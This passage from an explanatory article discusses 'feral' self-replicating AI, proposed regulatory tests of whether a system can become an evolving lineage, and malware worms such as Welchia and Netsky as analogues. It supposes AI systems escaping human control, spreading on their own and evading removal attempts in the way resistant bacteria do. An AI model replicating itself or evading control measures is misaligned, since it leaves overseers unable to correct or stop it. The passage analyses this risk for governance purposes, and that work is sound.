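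Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would turn this into an assessment that regulators could apply. They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in those instances, what produces the changes, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would consider these factors together to answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?" Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

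### Software that attacks its rivals

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to feral AI. They copy themselves without supervision, but Boudry and Friederich class most of them as replicators that do not mutate, so their spread is not evolution in the full sense. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but their programmers designed them to do so.

Some self-spreading programs, called worms, have removed other worms. In 2003 Welchia spread from computer to computer, deleting a worm called Blaster and trying to install the update that protected against it. Welchia also generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. In 2004 versions of the Netsky worm removed rivals called MyDoom and Bagle. Programmers wrote these attacks into the worms, so the attacks did not arise from copying errors. The worms did not need their rivals' code or remains to make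 copies, so this was interference rather than predation.

Accurate copying would not have prevented any of this, because it preserves whatever a replicator's author wrote, including instructions to attack. Safeguards against mutation therefore protect only against replicators that change after release, not those that people design as exploiters.

If AI systems did become feral, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, because any control that is not fully effective favours the systems that can evade it. Boudry agrees, and thinks such systems will probably escape eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a lasting arms race instead of a catastrophe, because attackers and defenders have competed over malware for decades with no permanent winner, and because predators rarely kill off all their prey.

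The history of malware is limited evidence for this because attackers and defenders have both depended on human programmers to devise new methods, so neither could change much faster than the other. A feral AI system that could rewrite itself would not have that limit, though defenders' AI systems might not either.
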